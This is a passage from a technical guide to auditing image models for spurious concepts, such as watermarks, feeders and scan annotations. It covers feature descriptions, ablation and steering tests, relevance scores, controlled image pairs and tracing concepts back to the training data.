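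A description is too broad if it leaves out a condition. For example, "bird" is too broad for a unit that responds only to flying birds. The auditor will not see this from the exemplars, since they all show birds. The near misses are there to help the auditor find birds that leave the unit inactive.

Testing a description only on pictures generated from it has the reverse problem. Pictures generated from the words "black cat" may all activate a unit that responds to every cat, so "black cat" looks like a perfect description even though it is too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng warn that such tests favour narrow descriptions. Dreyer and colleagues' test with generated pictures has the same weakness.

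Optimised images can suggest a detail that hardly matters in photographs. Those for the high-low frequency detectors showed only greens and magentas on the finely textured side. Schubert and colleagues trace this to the inputs for fine texture, which also respond slightly to bright greens and magentas. Optimisation exaggerated this weak preference until it looked like part of the concept. Some images also contained patterns along the boundary that were probably outside the area the neuron effectively responds to. Optimised images are a good source of hypotheses, but the auditor should test these on real photographs before including them in a description.

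### When to record a concept as unexplained

No cutoff score makes a description acceptable, but a reasonable minimum is that it predicts the unit's activations on new images clearly better than descriptions written for other units in the same layer. The auditor should record the concept as unexplained if the description fails this test, if two quite different descriptions predict equally well and no available image distinguishes them, or if a description only works as a long list of unrelated exceptions.

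Forcing a label on a unit that no one can explain does more harm than leaving it with a number. Someone who reads "bin" in a report has no reason to look at the pictures again, whereas "feature 2,113, unexplained" shows that the unit still needs an explanation. An unexplained unit can also go through the remaining steps of the audit, because removing a direction or tracing its exemplars does not require a name.

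The entry should contain exemplars from the whole activation range, the near misses, and every description the auditor tried, with its score and the images that contradicted it. If a description worked for only part of the range, the entry should specify that part. "Watermarks above an activation of 6, unexplained below" is more useful than "watermarks" or "unexplained" alone.

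## Testing whether the model uses the concept

An auditor can learn from a good description what a unit responds to, but not whether the model's output depends on that unit. Tests for this dependence range from scores computed for a single image to experiments with specially made images, and a positive result is stronger evidence in some tests than in others.

### Readable but unused

A model can contain a concept without using it. For example, a layer might have two activations, $x_1$ for horns and $x_2$ for grass, and the rest of the model might compute the ox score as $f=3x_1$. Pictures with grass have $x_2=2$ and pictures without it have $x_2=0$, so a probe that reads $x_2$ detects grass perfectly. But if the auditor sets $x_2$ to zero for an ox on grass, at $(2,2)$, the score stays at 6 because $f$ doesn't depend on $x_2$.

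The auditor can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose they find the grass direction by subtracting averages in a collection where every picture with grass shows an ox, at $(2,2)$, and every other picture shows neither, at $(0,0)$. The direction is then $\mathbf{t}=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which mixes horns and grass equally. Removing it from an ox on bare ground, at $(2,0)$, gives $(1,-1)$, and the score falls from 6 to 3. The auditor would conclude that the model relies on grass, although this picture contains no grass. An effect on the output shows that the direction matters, but the direction may not represent the concept it is named after.

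### Relevance scores

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse heatmaps, starts at the output and works back through the layers. In its simplest form, each unit $i$ receives a share of the relevance $R_j$ of every neuron $j$ above it, in proportion to what it fed into that neuron:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}a_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

In concept relevance propagation, the auditor produces a heatmap for a chosen unit by setting the relevance of every other unit in the layer to zero and passing only that unit's share of the relevance on to the pixels. For the ox on grass, this correctly assigns a relevance of 6 to the horns and 0 to the grass.

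A high score means that the unit contributed to this output under the method's rules for dividing the output among units. The output still might not change if the unit were removed. Suppose the output is the smaller of 1 and $a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two units and both equal 1. Proportional sharing gives each unit half of the output. The gradient gives each unit zero, because a small change in either leaves the output at 1. Removing one unit has no effect, but removing both takes the output to zero.

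Relevance scores are cheap, so they are a good way to choose which units to test further. The control is to compare the chosen units with randomly chosen ones. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, did this for SAE features in three vision transformers. They estimated how much a feature $u$ affects the class score $m$ through a feature $d$ in the next layer as

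$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u_0),$$

where $u_0$ is the median activation of $u$ across the dataset. They selected the highest-scoring features in each layer and checked the selection on 1,500 ImageNet pictures. One check kept only the selected features and the other removed them, replacing their activations with medians. The figures are averages over selections of different sizes.

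| Model | Score kept, selected features only | Score kept, random features only | Score lost, selected features removed | Score lost, random features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised transformer | 94.1% | 30.2% | 99.6% | 78.1% |
| DINOv2 | 85.1% | 27.5% | 99.8% | 90.1% |
| CLIP | 82.3% | 27.0% | 99.7% | 84.4% |

In DINOv2, removing the selected features causes a loss of 99.8%, but removing random features causes a loss of 90.1%. Removing features from every layer at once does so much damage that almost any selection seems necessary. A test that keeps only the selected features distinguishes them from random ones far better.

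The results also depend on how the researchers computed the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers. The selected features preserved 82.3% of CLIP's score with a correction for this noise, but only 52.2% without it. A low relevance score from raw gradients is therefore weak evidence that a feature is unimportant.

### Ablation

To ablate a direction $\mathbf{t}$ of length one, the auditor replaces the amount of it in the activations with a fixed value $c$ and runs the rest of the model:

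$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-(\mathbf{t}^\top\mathbf{x}-c)\,\mathbf{t}.$$

A change in the output shows that later layers use this direction on these images. Setting $c=0$ removes the activation's component along the direction, but zero may be an abnormal value. If the projection lies between 3 and 5 for every real image, setting it to zero puts the model in a state that no real image produces, and the output may change for that reason alone. The average or median projection is then a better choice for $c$.

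Even a common value can be abnormal in combination with the others. The auditor can check this with the squared distance

$$D^2=(\mathbf{x}'-\boldsymbol\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}'-\boldsymbol\mu),$$

where $\boldsymbol\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the layer's activations on real images. Take two activations with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.95. An image at $(2,2)$ has $D^2=4.1$, which is fairly ordinary. Setting the second activation to its average gives $(2,0)$, with $D^2=41$. Zero is a perfectly normal value for that activation, but not when the other one is at 2.

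Ablating an SAE feature needs one more precaution because the SAE doesn't reconstruct the activations perfectly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) uses the following procedure.

1. Encode the activations $\mathbf{x}$ as features $\mathbf{z}$ and decode them to get the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
2. Save the error $\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
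3. Change the chosen feature from $z_k$ to $z_k'$.
4. Decode again and add $\mathbf{e}$ back.
5. Run the rest of the model and compare its output with the original output.

Adding the reconstruction error back after the edit gives $\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+(z_k'-z_k)\,\mathbf{d}_k$, so the activations change only along the feature's direction. In the two-neuron example from the extraction step, the SAE reconstructed the activations $(1.5,\,0.87)$ as $(1.5,\,0)$. Switching off its one active feature and decoding without the error would give $(0,0)$, which also deletes the 0.87 that the SAE missed. Adding the error back gives $(0,\,0.87)$.

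The researchers applied this to an SAE with 24,576 features, trained on layer 11 of CLIP. They also trained a linear classifier on CLIP's output to recognise 200 bird species, with 79.9% accuracy. When they suppressed a feature for blue feathers in a picture of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a feature for yellow feathers changed the prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, and suppressing one for a black necklace changed it from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler.

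A second experiment used a linear layer trained on DINOv2 to label each part of a scene. Suppressing a sand feature in every patch changed the label of the sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels mostly unchanged. Suppressing a car feature also removed a van from the labeled scene, which suggests that "car" is too narrow a description of that feature.

These examples are persuasive because the outputs changed as the descriptions predicted. Random damage could easily make the classifier miss a blue jay, but it would be less likely to produce a lookalike that differs in the suppressed marking. However, the examples are single images, and the study gives neither a success rate nor a comparison with random directions, so its claim that SAEs can *reliably* identify and manipulate features is too strong. The bird experiment also tests a classifier that the researchers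 added to CLIP. Another classifier on the same activations might not use blue feathers, so an auditor has to run the test with the output layer that people actually use.

Researchers can also ablate many features at once. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) let CLIP classify images with only a chosen subset of its SAE features. They concluded from their ablations that the features have a crucial effect on CLIP's predictions. This supports using SAE features for an audit, but it doesn't show that any particular feature matters.

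### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\alpha\,\mathbf{t}.$$

Unlike ablation, steering can test a concept's direction on pictures in which the concept is absent. For example, an auditor can add a watermark direction, scaled by $\alpha$, to the model's activations on pictures without watermarks and check whether the "horse" score rises. However, the auditor can make $\alpha$ as large as they like, and a large enough push in almost any direction will change the output.

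The usual control is to push equally far in random directions, but this is easy to pass. In a layer with 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about $1/\sqrt{768}\approx0.036$. A random push therefore moves the activations very little along the few directions that the output depends on, while most directions extracted from real activations overlap with them more. A stricter control is to push equally far along other features from the same SAE. If the watermark feature were no different from 99 unrelated features, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of raising the horse score more than all of them. Ablation needs the same control, with the size of the change matched for each image.

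The auditor should also try a range of strengths and record where the activations leave their normal range. An effect that starts small and grows steadily within that range is good evidence that the model uses the direction. If the effect appears only outside that range, as happened for age in the gorilla model, it may just mean that the model is no longer working properly. SAE features with ReLU are never negative on real images, so any strength that makes one negative is outside the normal range.

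A change in the score doesn't reveal what the push changed. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, therefore turn the edited activations back into a picture. They scale the chosen feature by a factor $\gamma$,

$$\mathbf{h}_p'=\mathbf{h}_p+(\gamma-1)\,z_{p,k}\,\mathbf{w}_k,$$

where $\mathbf{h}_p$ is the activation vector of patch $p$ and $\mathbf{w}_k$ is the feature's direction. With $\gamma=0$ this is ablation, and with $\gamma>1$ it strengthens the feature. They edit only the smallest set of patches that holds at least 80% of the feature's activation, with a minimum of four, so that the rest of the picture stays the same.

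One way to test whether the edited pictures help to interpret a feature is to have a multimodal model predict which of two new images would activate the feature more. Guessing would score 50%. For features of DINOv3 on photographs of North American birds, GPT-5.6-Terra scored 66.3% with exemplars and 68.2% when it also saw the edits. Adding images with low activations instead of the edits raised the score to 73.0%, and using all three together raised it to 74.8%. On ImageNet, adding the edits lowered the score from 74.7% to 71.4%. The edited pictures therefore help modestly with subtle differences between birds but can mislead elsewhere.

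### Pictures that contain only the feature

An auditor can also test the model without editing its activations, by showing it pictures that contain the suspicious feature but not the object. If the model still predicts the object's class, the feature is enough to trigger the prediction. Dreyer and colleagues ran this kind of test with generated scenes that had no ox.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, did this on a large scale with photographs. They call a spurious feature harmful if it triggers the class without the object. Their starting point was an adversarially robust ResNet50, a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations of its last feature layer and $\mathbf{w}_k$ the weights for class $k$. They multiplied the two entry by entry to get $\psi_k(x)$, whose entries add up to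 the class score apart from a constant. They then ran a principal component analysis on $\psi_k$ over the training images of that class. With $\mathbf{v}_l$ for the $l$-th component, $\bar\psi_k$ for the class average and $\mathbf{1}$ for a vector of ones, the component's share of the score is

$$\alpha_l(x)=(\mathbf{1}^\top\mathbf{v}_l)\;\mathbf{v}_l^\top\big(\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k\big).$$

These shares add up exactly to the difference between the image's score and the score of an average training image of the class. Suppose there are two entries, and an image differs from the average by $(3,1)$, so its score differs by 4. The component $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ contributes $\sqrt2\times4/\sqrt2=4$, the whole difference. The component $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ contributes nothing, however much the images vary along it, because its entries add up to zero. Like the grass, it can be read out but isn't used in the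 score.

For each class, the researchers took the 128 components with the most variance. They generated a picture for each by starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to raise $\alpha_l$, and kept the ten components whose pictures the model most confidently assigned to the class. A machine learning researcher then looked at these pictures, the top five training images for each component, and heatmaps. A component counted as spurious if its generated picture showed mainly something other than the class object, the training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly outside the object. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

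For "hummingbird", one component responded to bird feeders. A feeder is fully visible in 15% of the class's training images and partly visible in another 15%. The robust network and three ordinary ones classified pictures of feeders without any bird as "hummingbird". They did so even when bees were sitting on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

The researchers found such pictures by sorting the 9 million photographs in the OpenImages collection by $\alpha_l$. Many of those for "hummingbird" showed red flowers but no feeder, and they had to search Flickr for more pictures of feeders. The feeders have parts that imitate flowers, so "bird feeder" may be too narrow a name for what the networks respond to. Feeders without red or flower-like parts would be a useful control.

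The Spurious ImageNet test set covers 100 of the spurious features, with 75 pictures for each. Two people confirmed that each picture contained the feature but not the class object. A model's score is its AUROC for separating these pictures from test images of the class, averaged over the 100 classes. A model that ignores the features should score 1.

| Model | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUROC |
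|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| EVA-G | larger image collections | 89.8% | 0.919 |

ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, has a separate class for bird feeders, so it makes sense that models trained on it do better. But some classes, such as "flagpole" and "bookshop", were still strongly affected.

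The researchers included a picture only if at least two of four networks had misclassified it as the class in question. One of the four was the robust ResNet50, so the selection partly explains that network's low score. The test can show that a feature sometimes triggers a class, but not how often an ordinary picture of a feeder would trigger the class.

The same work combines this test with ablation. Its repair method, SpuFix, subtracts the positive contributions of the components labelled spurious. For the robust network, this raised the mean AUROC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Some of the lost accuracy came from pictures labelled "balance beam" or "puck" in which the object was often not visible, so the model had relied on the shortcut to classify them correctly. A small drop in accuracy after an ablation therefore doesn't necessarily mean the ablation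 did harm.

The models in the table all date from 2023 or earlier. Kim and colleagues later used the same score on a supervised vision transformer, for seven classes with known shortcuts. For each class, they traced the features behind the prediction for a single picture, picked out the spurious one by eye, and removed it. For "freight car", this was a graffiti feature in layer 9, which fed into the model's freight car feature along with features for containers and wheels. The mean AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, compared with 0.917 for SpuFix, and overall accuracy fell only from 0.849 to 0.848. The feature found in one picture evidently affected predictions for others too. Removing other features for comparison, such as the one for wheels, would have shown how specific the improvement was to the spurious ones.

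### Pairs that differ in the feature alone

Pictures that contain only the feature show that it can trigger a prediction, but not that the model relies on it when the object is present. To test for this reliance, the auditor needs pairs of pictures that differ only in the feature.

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) made such pairs by adding noise to part of a picture. It distinguishes spurious features from core features, which are always part of the object. Crowd workers judged five neurons from a robust ResNet-50 for each of 232 ImageNet classes. A majority of workers judged 160 of the 1,160 neuron-class combinations, across 93 classes, to be spurious.

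For each neuron, the researchers took the 65 images of the class that activated it most and used its heatmap as a mask $\mathbf{m}$, with values from 0 to 1. They then added random noise $\mathbf{z}$ only where the mask was active:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\sigma\,(\mathbf{z}\odot\mathbf{m}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\sigma$ sets the strength. They chose noise over black patches because models had never trained on pictures with blacked-out regions, and any drop in accuracy might have come from the strange black shape.

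An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the pictures of drakes (male ducks). Adding noise to a spurious feature, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to a core feature, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Across all classes, four standard models lost about as much accuracy from noise in spurious regions as from noise in core regions.

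Water usually takes up more of the picture than a head, so the total noise added to it might have been larger. The researchers repeated the comparison with noise of similar overall size and found similar trends. But the same amount of noise may alter smooth water more than feathers, because it gives the water a texture it didn't have. The drake result shows that the model is sensitive to the water region, but not quite that it treats water as evidence for a duck. Adding noise to an equally smooth region with no suspicious feature would be a useful control.

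If the auditor can add or remove the feature itself, the test is more direct. For each picture without the feature, $x^-$, make one version with it, $x^+$, and another with a control edit of the same size in the same place, $x^c$. The effect is

$$E=\operatorname{mean}\big[f(x^+)-f(x^-)\big]-\operatorname{mean}\big[f(x^c)-f(x^-)\big].$$

For a copyright tag, the control could be a box of scrambled letters. If the tag raises the horse score by 0.30 on average and the scrambled box raises it by 0.04, the effect of the tag is 0.26. This comparison gives the best evidence that the model uses a visual property, because it doesn't depend on having found the right direction. Its weakness is that an image generator may change more of the image than the auditor asked for.

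The result doesn't show which unit carries the effect. To find out, the auditor can run $x^+$ through the model but give a unit the activation it had for $x^-$. If the effect drops from 0.26 to 0.05, that unit carries about 80% of it.

In a vision transformer, information from elsewhere in the picture can make a patch active, so an auditor choosing where to edit shouldn't assume that a unit's evidence lies where its activation is highest. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature for roaring faces that needs eyes and a nose, not just an open mouth. They traced each feature's activation back to the input patches that caused it. Inserting or removing these patches switched features on and off more effectively than doing the same with the most active patches. An auditor who edited only the mouth might wrongly conclude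 that the model ignores the face.

### The "hand" unit in an object detector

In *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) trained an SAE on Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects named in a text prompt. For each SAE unit, they looked at the 64 strongest activations on photographs from the COCO dataset, each of which corresponds to a box that may contain an object. One unit responded strongly to boxes containing hands. It was often active when the model predicted things that people hold, such as a knife or a mobile phone, even when the object was missing or hard to make out. The researchers suggest that the model might sometimes use the hand as a shortcut, but their conclusion goes further and refers to spurious correlations that harm the model's reliability.

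The exemplars show that the unit responds to hands and that the model wrongly predicts a phone in some of the same boxes, but they don't show that the hand causes those predictions. A dark sleeve or a phone-shaped shadow might cause them instead. The unit may also respond to "something held in a hand", in which case its activity could be a result of the model's guess rather than its cause. And because the exemplars include only the strongest activations, they can't show how often the model predicts a phone for an empty hand compared with a similar box without a hand.

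BlueGlass, the software the paper introduces, can change activations, so the missing test would be fairly easy to run. The auditor would collect pictures of empty hands held as if around a phone, and of phones lying on tables, and then ablate the hand unit. If the hand is a shortcut, the phone score should fall for the empty hands and stay about the same for the phones on tables. Ablating other units active in the same boxes should have less effect. The hand unit is a good candidate for a shortcut, but no one has yet shown that it affects the output.

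### When ablation finds nothing

Ablation can miss a concept that the model uses if the model encodes it more than once. In the earlier example with output $\min(1,\,a+b)$, ablating either unit has no effect because the other is enough. An auditor who tested the units one at a time would conclude that the model uses neither.

Vision transformers can hold many such copies. Kim and colleagues average each feature over all tokens partly because many tokens encode similar features. Removing a concept from one patch may therefore leave it in neighbouring patches, and the class token may already hold a copy from an earlier layer. An extraction method can also split one concept between several units. In the feeder example, one component covered whole feeders and another covered parts of them, so ablating only the first would underestimate how much the model relies on feeders.

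The auditor can check for remaining copies of the concept by training a new probe on the activations after the ablation. A new probe is needed because the old one may detect only the direction that the ablation removed. If the new probe still detects the concept, the ablation was incomplete, and its lack of effect is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. The auditor can then remove the concept from all tokens, or remove several related units together. Larger ablations need a control of the same size, because removing many random features also does serious damage.

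Pairs of edited pictures avoid this problem because changing the picture changes every copy of the concept in the model at once. If adding a copyright tag changes the output but ablating the tag unit doesn't, the model uses the tag through other units as well, and the auditor should look for them. Without suitable pairs, the auditor should record that ablating this unit alone had no effect, not that the model doesn't use the concept.

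## Finding where the concept occurs in the training data

If adding a copyright tag to a picture raises the "horse" score, the auditor will want to know where the model could have learned about such tags. With access to the training images, the auditor can run them all through the model, find those that activate the tag unit, and count how many came from each class, website and camera. This form of tracing takes the least computation, because each image needs only one pass through the model and the model doesn't have to be retrained.

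### From activations to a table

The auditor has to count every image on which the unit is active, not just the strongest exemplars. The top 30 images may all come from one class even though the unit is also active on a thousand images from other classes.

1. Run each training image through the model, with the same resizing as in training, and save the unit's highest activation in that image.
2. Choose a cut-off above which the unit counts as active. Inspecting random images just above and just below it helps to put it in a sensible place.
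3. Add what is known about each image, such as its label, source website or institution, date, camera or scanner, and caption.
4. For each label, source and so on, compute the share of images on which the unit is active, and compare it with the share among all other images. Keep the raw counts as well.
5. Repeat the count with a higher and a lower cut-off.

If several neurons share a concept, checking only one of them will miss some images of that concept. Dreyer and colleagues suggest searching for all the neurons that match a description, keeping those relevant to the output, and collecting the images that activate the group.

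Some images will contain the concept without activating the unit. The auditor can estimate how many by checking a random sample of inactive images. If 4 out of 200 inactive images in a class contain the tag, and the class has 1,040 inactive images, about 21 images with the tag are missing from the count.

Image metadata is often incomplete because many websites delete camera data when somebody uploads a photograph. The auditor should treat "missing" as its own value, since it may indicate that an image came from a particular website. For models trained on captioned images without class labels, the auditor can instead count how often each word appears in the captions. The auditor can also check whether the captions mention the concept, since training a model to match images with captions rewards learning anything the two share.

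A very large collection may require sampling. In a random sample of a million images, a concept that occurs once in 100,000 images will appear about ten times, which is too few to compare how often it occurs on different websites. Sampling each class or source separately gives better counts for the small classes and sources.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a class has 1,300 training images, and the unit is active on 260 of them, or 20%. It is active on 0.1% of images in the rest of the training set, so the concept is 200 times as common in this class as elsewhere. The auditor then divides the class's images by source.

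| Source of the class's images | Images | Unit active | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One website | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| All other sources | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The website supplied 23% of the class's images but 92% of the active ones. This suggests that the website's images share some visual property, perhaps a watermark or a studio backdrop, and that the model could have learned from them to associate that property with the class.

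The 20 active images from other sources are worth inspecting, which takes only a few minutes. Even without the website's images, the concept is 20 times as common in the class as elsewhere (2% against 0.1%). The 20 images might be copies of the website's pictures reposted on other sites, or the unit might respond to something broader than the watermark, such as any white lettering.

The ratio of 200 also doesn't show how many active images lie outside the class. If the training set has 1,000 classes of this size, 0.1% of the images outside the class is about 1,300, five times the number of active images in the class. The auditor should check whether these 1,300 images come from the same website. If the website supplied 1,500 images to other classes and 1,200 of them are active, the property is associated with the website regardless of what the picture shows. If only three are active, the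 property is specific to the website's pictures of this class.

The table doesn't prove that the 240 images taught the model the concept. The model may have learned it from the 1,300 images in other classes, or during an earlier stage of training on different data, so deleting the 240 images might change nothing. The table also doesn't show that the website itself matters, because one photographer could have taken all 240 pictures with the same lens in the same field. They would then be much weaker evidence than 240 independent pictures.

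Searching many tables at once will also produce coincidences. With 16,384 features and 100 websites, there are about 1.6 million pairs, so a pattern with a 1 in 10,000 chance of arising by accident in any one pair would appear in around 160 of them. The auditor can guard against this by finding the pattern in one half of the images and checking it in the other, keeping all the pictures from one photographer or session in the same half.

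Sometimes the table shows that the unit is active on a similar share of images in every class and from every source, so there is no particular source to trace the concept to. This seems likely for basic visual properties, such as the contrast between fine and smooth texture that high-low frequency detectors respond to.

### X-rays from two sources

A medical dataset shows how a source can become a shortcut. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, imitated the early pandemic, when there were few X-rays of COVID-19 patients. They merged chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with a smaller collection hosted on GitHub, which came from many places. The training set looked like this:

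| Source | COVID-19 | No COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0 | 2,552 |
| GitHub | 272 | 168 |

Every positive image came from GitHub, so anything that distinguishes the two collections helps predict the disease. The researchers passed the images through PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images and captions, and trained a linear classifier on its outputs. The classifier's class-balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, was 88.6% on the test set.

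The classifier correctly rejected all 45 NIH test images but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 GitHub images without it (40%). Its class-balanced accuracy on all the GitHub images was only 75.2%. Heatmaps suggested that the false alarms occurred because the classifier relied heavily on annotations on the scans. It treated annotations in the upper right corner as evidence against COVID-19, and the negative GitHub images had different annotations from the NIH images.

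Anyone who had made the table would have seen the danger, but this requires knowing where each image came from. The researchers therefore also used a method that needs neither sources nor labels, called BiLRP, which explains why a model treats two images as similar. If $\Phi(\mathbf{x})$ is the model's representation of an image, the similarity of two images is

$$y=\Phi(\mathbf{x})^\top\Phi(\mathbf{x}')=\sum_k\Phi_k(\mathbf{x})\,\Phi_k(\mathbf{x}').$$

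BiLRP runs layer-wise relevance propagation on each entry $\Phi_k$ for both images, multiplies every contribution in one image by every contribution in the other, and adds up the results:

$$\text{BiLRP}(y)=\sum_k \text{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(\mathbf{x})\big)\otimes\text{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(\mathbf{x}')\big).$$

Here $\otimes$ is the outer product, a table of all pairwise products. Each cell gives the contribution of one pair of regions, one from each picture.

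Suppose two pictures of trucks have the representations $(2,1)$ and $(3,1)$. In both, the first entry comes entirely from a logo and the second entirely from the truck. The similarity is $2\times3+1\times1=7$. BiLRP assigns 6 to the pair of logos and 1 to the pair of trucks, so the model's similarity score comes mainly from the logos.

BiLRP traced the similarity within pairs of COVID-positive scans to text-like annotations in both images. An auditor could run BiLRP on a few hundred pairs to decide which columns the table needs.

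### Logos, faces and anglers

Kauffmann and colleagues then applied BiLRP to three general-purpose models, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are self-supervised and, like DINO, learn by matching altered crops of the same picture. All three used the ResNet50 architecture, as did a supervised model included for comparison.

For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP based the similarity on a logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins based it on the trucks. For pictures of people holding fish, the supervised model focused on the fish, but the other three models responded little to it. CLIP responded mainly to faces, and SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded mainly to bodies.

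To measure the consequences, the researchers trained linear classifiers on each model's representations to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They then added a logo to every truck picture in the test set and separated the fish pictures with people from those without.

| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
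| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The truck test used the same 400 pictures with and without the logo, and only CLIP did noticeably worse when the logo was added. In 55.1% of its errors on the pictures with logos, CLIP labeled the picture a garbage truck, compared with less than 15% for the other models. Removing the five feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text raised its accuracy on these pictures to 85.0%, without lowering its accuracy on the originals.

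The fish result is harder to interpret. A person in the picture doesn't help tell the fish apart if every picture has a person or none does, so a classifier that uses people as a clue should do worse on both subsets. The supervised model lost 4.3 percentage points on pictures without people, slightly more than SimCLR's 3.8, so it may use the clue too. However, the subsets also contain different mixtures of fish. In the subset with people, the researchers reduced the weight of the larger classes so that each counted as ten pictures. That subset therefore counts as at most 160 pictures, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance.

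The kinds of errors are more informative. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins misclassified pictures with people, more than 70% of their wrong answers were among the six classes whose images most often show people, such as coho and tench, compared with 55.4% for the supervised model.

### The objective also selects concepts

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts come less from the data than from the way the models learn. Comparing CLIP with the other models cannot establish this, because they were trained on different data. CLIP learned from captioned Internet pictures, and the standard versions of SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned from ImageNet. CLIP's sensitivity to logos could come from its captions, its pictures or both.

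The comparison between the two self-supervised models and the supervised one is cleaner because all three had the same architecture and learned from ImageNet, with the same photographs of people holding coho. The number of these photographs therefore can't explain why the self-supervised models responded mainly to the person and the supervised one to the fish. The training objective must also have influenced which concept each model responded to.

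The proposed mechanism is plausible. SimCLR has to match two crops of the same picture. A person in the middle will appear in most crops, but a logo in the corner often won't. If a crop includes the logo 30% of the time, two independent crops both include it only 9% of the time, so the logo is rarely useful for matching them. But text in a picture can help CLIP match the picture to the right caption. The researchers didn't test these explanations by retraining the models with different crops or captions.

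CLIP's training made lettering easy to read from its activations, but the garbage truck classifier had to learn from ImageNet's truck pictures that a logo goes with garbage trucks. An auditor who looked only at CLIP's training data would miss where the classifier learned that association.

A concept can also come from the software that prepares the images. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a detector of manufacturing defects that compares the pixels of a new picture with those of defect-free training pictures. They had shrunk the pictures with a simple method that leaves fine, noise-like detail, and the detector relied partly on that detail. When they switched to a method that smooths it away, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. A table that lists only websites and cameras would miss this cause, so it should also record how each image was resized and compressed.

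### Which stage of training introduced the concept

Many models are trained in several stages on different data. PubMedCLIP, for example, began as CLIP, learned from captioned radiology images, and then supplied the representations for the COVID-19 classifier. An auditor who has checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) can look for the concept in each one.

The auditor doesn't need to name the concept for this, because the final model can supply the labels. The auditor trains a new probe for each checkpoint, using images that activate the unit as positives and images from the same classes that don't activate it as negatives. As in the example of polar bears and zoos, the probe's training and test images should come from different sources.

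If the checkpoint has an output for the class, the auditor should also measure how much the concept affects that output. In the following invented example, the effect is how much the class score rises when the auditor adds a copyright tag to a picture.

| Checkpoint | Probe's AUROC for the tag | Effect of adding the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.58 | no output for the class |
| After pretraining | 0.95 | no output for the class |
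| After one pass of fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| End of fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.26 |

Here, the model learned to detect the tag during pretraining and to connect it to the class during fine-tuning. The auditor should therefore search the pretraining images to explain why the model can detect tags, and the fine-tuning images to explain why the tag raises this class's score. In the gorilla model, too, the pretrained backbone already contained the concept that the auditors later found.

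If the AUROC had risen only during fine-tuning, that would be weaker evidence that the concept came from the fine-tuning data, because the pretrained model might have already encoded the tag in a different layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Testing several layers would help rule out the first possibility.

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so a neuron often keeps its role, and the auditor can compare its exemplars before and after. Separately trained models have no such correspondence between neurons. To compare these, Dreyer and colleagues reuse the average exemplar embeddings $\boldsymbol\vartheta$ from the sorting step. They find each neuron's best match in the other model and average over all neurons:

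$$S_{\mathcal{M}\to\mathcal{N}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{\boldsymbol\vartheta\in\mathcal{M}}\max_{\boldsymbol\vartheta'\in\mathcal{N}}s(\boldsymbol\vartheta,\boldsymbol\vartheta').$$

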